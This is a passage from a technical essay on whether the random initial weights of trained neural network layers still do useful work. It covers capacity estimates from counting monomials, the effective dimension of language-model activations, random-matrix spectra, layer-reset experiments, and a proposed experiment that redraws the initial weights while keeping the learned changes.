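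The random part still affects the function after a large step. With t = v·x and cᵢ = ημ₁aᵢ, neuron i computes σ(cᵢt + wᵢ·x), where wᵢ·x acts like a random bias that changes with the input. Averaging over wᵢ gives a smooth function of t, and the main correction is wᵢ·x times another smooth function of t. A readout can combine such terms to form products like t·x₅. These products are quadratic, so random features cannot compute them at a width proportional to d.

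The readout needs on the order of d features for each power of t that it combines freely with every coordinate, so a width of a few times d allows only a few powers. If the target depends only on t, the products of these powers with the coordinates are noise that the readout has to average out. If the target also depends on other directions, W0 supplies that part of the function, and the learned direction makes that part more complex than W0 alone would allow.

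Later work refines this picture but keeps to a single step:

- *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step* (2023) examines which nonlinear features appear as the step size grows.
- *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (2024) models the trained layer as frozen random weights plus a rank-one "spike", and derives the test error of a readout fitted to it.
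- *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) allows inputs that vary much more in some directions than in others, and finds that a matrix of rank two often describes the gradient better than one of rank one.

To leading order, the change in this first step depends on the data and the starting readout, but not on W0. Replacing W0 with a fresh draw and refitting the readout should therefore give an equally good network. The next gradient depends on how W0 and the first change combine, so this near-independence may not last through hundreds of thousands of steps.

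### A capacity estimate

Even where independence fails, the number of features limits what a layer can pass on. Language models commonly have layers with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 neurons. All linear readouts of such a layer lie in one space of at most 16,384 dimensions, however many functions the later layers use. The layer usually outputs only 4,096 numbers, so at most 4,096 independent combinations of its features reach the later layers.

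If the inputs spread evenly over all directions, W0 supports little beyond linear functions. There are 4,097 monomials of degree at most 1 in 4,096 variables, and 8,394,753 of degree at most 2. A layer's 16,384 random features are enough for linear functions but capture on average at most 0.2% of a purely quadratic one. Pooling the features of 32 such layers would raise this limit to about 6%.

The estimate changes greatly if the inputs vary in only 30 directions. There are then 5,456 monomials of degree at most 3 and 46,376 of degree at most 4, so there are enough features to potentially fit every cubic function of those directions. Having more features than monomials is necessary for a good fit but doesn't guarantee one.

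Thirty dimensions is plausible for some narrow tasks. In *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems*, Lee and Vijayan (2026) gave six language models prompts such as lists of countries and capitals, and recorded the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Its 30 most variable directions contained between 40% and 90% of the variance, so they sometimes left out more than half of it.

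Other researchers summarize the spread of variance by the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance in direction i. It equals k if the variance is spread evenly over k directions. It's also a reasonable replacement for d in the degree thresholds, because the cosine similarity of two independent, centred inputs typically has a magnitude of about 1/√(participation ratio), as it would if the inputs were spread evenly over that many dimensions.

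*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports ratios of about 3 to 7 in the part of the stream closest to the model's predictions, and 33 to 65 in the rest. The ratios varied with the prompts but did not grow with the model's width. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) reports a ratio of 19 in the final layer of Qwen2.5-7B, whose residual stream has 3,584 dimensions. In that layer, it takes 723 directions to account for 90% of the variance, and about 71% of the width to keep the model's perplexity (a measure of its prediction error) within 5% of normal.

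The table applies each of these numbers to a layer of 16,384 random neurons.

| Basis for the dimension | Dimension | Highest degree within reach | Monomials up to that degree | Monomials up to the next degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread over all inputs | 4,096 | 1 | 4,097 | 8,394,753 |
| Near-normal predictions, Qwen2.5-7B | about 2,540 | 1 | about 2,540 | about 3.2 million |
| 90% of variance, Qwen2.5-7B | 723 | 1 | 724 | 262,450 |
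| Participation ratio, highest reported outside the prediction interface | 65 | 2 | 2,211 | 50,116 |
| Thirty principal directions | 30 | 3 | 5,456 | 46,376 |
| Participation ratio, Qwen2.5-7B | 19 | 4 | 8,855 | 42,504 |

The same layer of the same model thus gives a degree of 1 or 4, depending on how one measures its dimension.

### Directions with little variance

Quemy's other experiments suggest that directions with little variance matter to the model's full prediction. In the final layer of GPT-2 small, two directions contain 90% of the variance, but replacing the activations along them with their average barely changes the predictions. Keeping only the 32 most variable directions preserves 99% of the variance but raises perplexity from 29.3 to 269.

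Another test shifted the final activations by a fixed distance in different directions and measured how much the predictions changed. Shifts along the eight directions in which the activations vary most changed the predictions by 0.12 nats on average (a nat is a unit of information), and shifts along eight random directions changed them by 0.56. Shifts along directions chosen for their effect on the predictions changed them by 6.0.

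Random neurons respond mainly to the high-variance directions, which here hardly affect the predictions. This is a problem for the view that the low effective dimension of activations makes random features sufficient.

Some useful functions need fewer directions. Quemy could approximate GPT-2's uncertainty about the next token from about six coordinates in a middle layer, and six variables have only 84 monomials of degree at most 3. But Quemy trained those coordinates for this purpose, and random neurons would benefit only if the same six directions dominated the layer's inputs.

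The measured dimensions also describe the residual stream itself, but most language models rescale the stream before passing it to each layer, which can change how much each direction varies. A better capacity estimate would use the layer's rescaled inputs and the directions that the function of interest depends on.

### What the count leaves out

A layer that can fit every cubic may still be bad at approximating steep functions such as thresholds and rapid waves, so counting monomials is little help in judging how well it approximates them.

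Depth can raise the polynomial degree quickly. A cubic of a cubic has degree 9, so two layers can compute a function that neither could compute alone. Later readouts still have at most 16,384 independent features to use from the second layer, but those features can include more useful functions if training has shaped the first layer.

Attention mixes tokens and applies an exponential, so its outputs are not low-degree polynomials of a single token's vector. Many models also use gated layers, in which each neuron multiplies two projections of the input. The dimension count still applies to any fixed set of outputs from such layers, but the layers don't meet the assumptions of the ReLU theorems.

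Random weights can still perform worse than trained ones even when they have these operations. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) compares six frozen layers from the language model Gemma 4 31B with six frozen random layers of the same width. The random layers supported some learning on copying and addition, but their training loss levelled off above that of the Gemma layers. On a third task, the loss with random layers stayed at chance level for 50,000 steps.

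### Weights that look random

Some researchers have concluded, without using the lower bounds, that the random part of a trained network is unimportant. They compare a weight matrix's singular values, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, with the Marchenko–Pastur law's prediction for a large random matrix. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) finds that large parts of the spectrum of singular values remain random after training. It concludes that most of the weight matrix contains no relevant information, and that the learned information may be confined to the largest singular values.

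Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, found more variation among the weight matrices of the language models BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B. The attention output matrices stay close to the random prediction. The query matrices, which help determine how much weight attention gives each token, depart from it much more, as do matrices in later layers. In some matrices the smallest singular values also depart from the random law, and the corresponding directions line up with directions in which the layer's inputs vary. Removing small singular values after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) significantly reduces performance, so these values are not necessarily noise.

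W0 could matter even if the spectrum were perfectly random. Two independent draws of a large random matrix have almost the same singular values, so we cannot tell from the spectrum whether later layers rely on the particular draw. We also cannot tell whether any of W0 remains, because noisy updates can add up to a matrix that looks random long after weight decay has removed the starting values.

The distribution of individual weights has the same limitation. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) shuffled the weights within each layer of a partly trained image network. This kept the same set of values in each layer, but the network then performed no better than one restarted from the original random weights.

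### Resetting whole layers

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, tested more directly whether particular random values matter. They replaced one layer's weights in a trained network with either the layer's own starting values or a fresh draw from the same distribution, then measured the accuracy without further training.

In a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained to recognize handwritten digits, resetting the first layer to its starting values greatly reduced accuracy. Resetting any other layer to its starting values had little effect. But replacing any layer's weights with new random ones reduced accuracy to chance.

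In the upper layers of this network, ΔW was therefore nearly unnecessary, while the particular values of W0 were essential. Treating W0 as noise and explaining only ΔW would have missed most of what these layers did. However, W0 did not necessarily perform a difficult computation. Zhang and colleagues describe such layers as random projections with nonlinearities, and the trained first layer may already have made the digits easy to separate. The next layer would then only need weights suited to this particular projection.

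Residual networks, in which each block adds its output to its input, behaved differently. Blocks that tolerated having their weights reset to their initial values usually also tolerated new random weights. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the input carried past the block dominates what the block adds.

In a further experiment, they kept most residual blocks at their random starting values throughout training, so that the other layers could adapt to them. On ImageNet, a 152-layer network trained this way had an error rate of 35.75%, compared with 31.74% after full training and 41.50% with the same blocks removed. The frozen blocks therefore helped this network, but they hurt a 50-layer one, which had an error rate of 44.36% with them and 41.50% without them. On the easier CIFAR-10 photographs, the 152-layer network did about equally well with the blocks frozen or removed.

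### Redrawing W0 while keeping ΔW

Zhang and colleagues' fresh draws removed the learned changes along with the starting values. To isolate the role of W0, an experimenter could keep ΔW and change only the random part:

W′ = cW0′ + ΔW,

where W0′ is a new draw from the same distribution. This requires the starting checkpoint, the learning-rate schedule and the weight decay. The experimenter would first measure the loss with no further training. The next stage would refit only the linear weights that read the layer's output, and a final stage would also retrain the layers before it. An unaltered copy of the network should receive the same extra training, since that alone could lower the loss.

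The three views predict different results.

| View | After redrawing W0 | After refitting the output weights | After retraining earlier layers too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features are too weak to matter | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Random features suffice for many ordinary functions | Loss rises | Most of the loss recovers | Little further recovery |
| Random weights are powerful among trained parts | Loss rises | Limited recovery | Most of the loss recovers |

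If the layer supplies ordinary random features, another random draw of the same width should work about as well once the readout has adjusted. If earlier layers have learned to route their signals to suit a particular draw, adjusting the readout will not compensate for a new one. The result could differ between layers of the same network.

The test is informative only if c is well above zero. In a model like OLMo-7B, redrawing the remaining share of W0 would change almost nothing, whichever view is correct. An early checkpoint, or a model trained without weight decay, would be more suitable.

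Redrawing W0 could also raise the loss even if W0 had never computed anything useful. Suppose training has cancelled a neuron's response to the irrelevant direction v. After the redraw, ΔW still contains the old cancellation, which no longer matches the random weights. The response to v, which had been zero, now has twice the variance that the leftover random weights would produce alone, so the network would do worse.

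The experimenter could check for this by comparing the variance of each neuron's input before and after the redraw. If ΔW is independent of W0, the variance should stay about the same on average. If the variance rises, the experimenter could estimate how ΔW depends linearly on W0 and apply the same rule to the new draw, so that the cancellation also applies to the new values. The estimate has to be restricted to a few directions, because in a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 neurons, an unrestricted least-squares fit would explain about a quarter of the variance of ΔW even if the two were unrelated.
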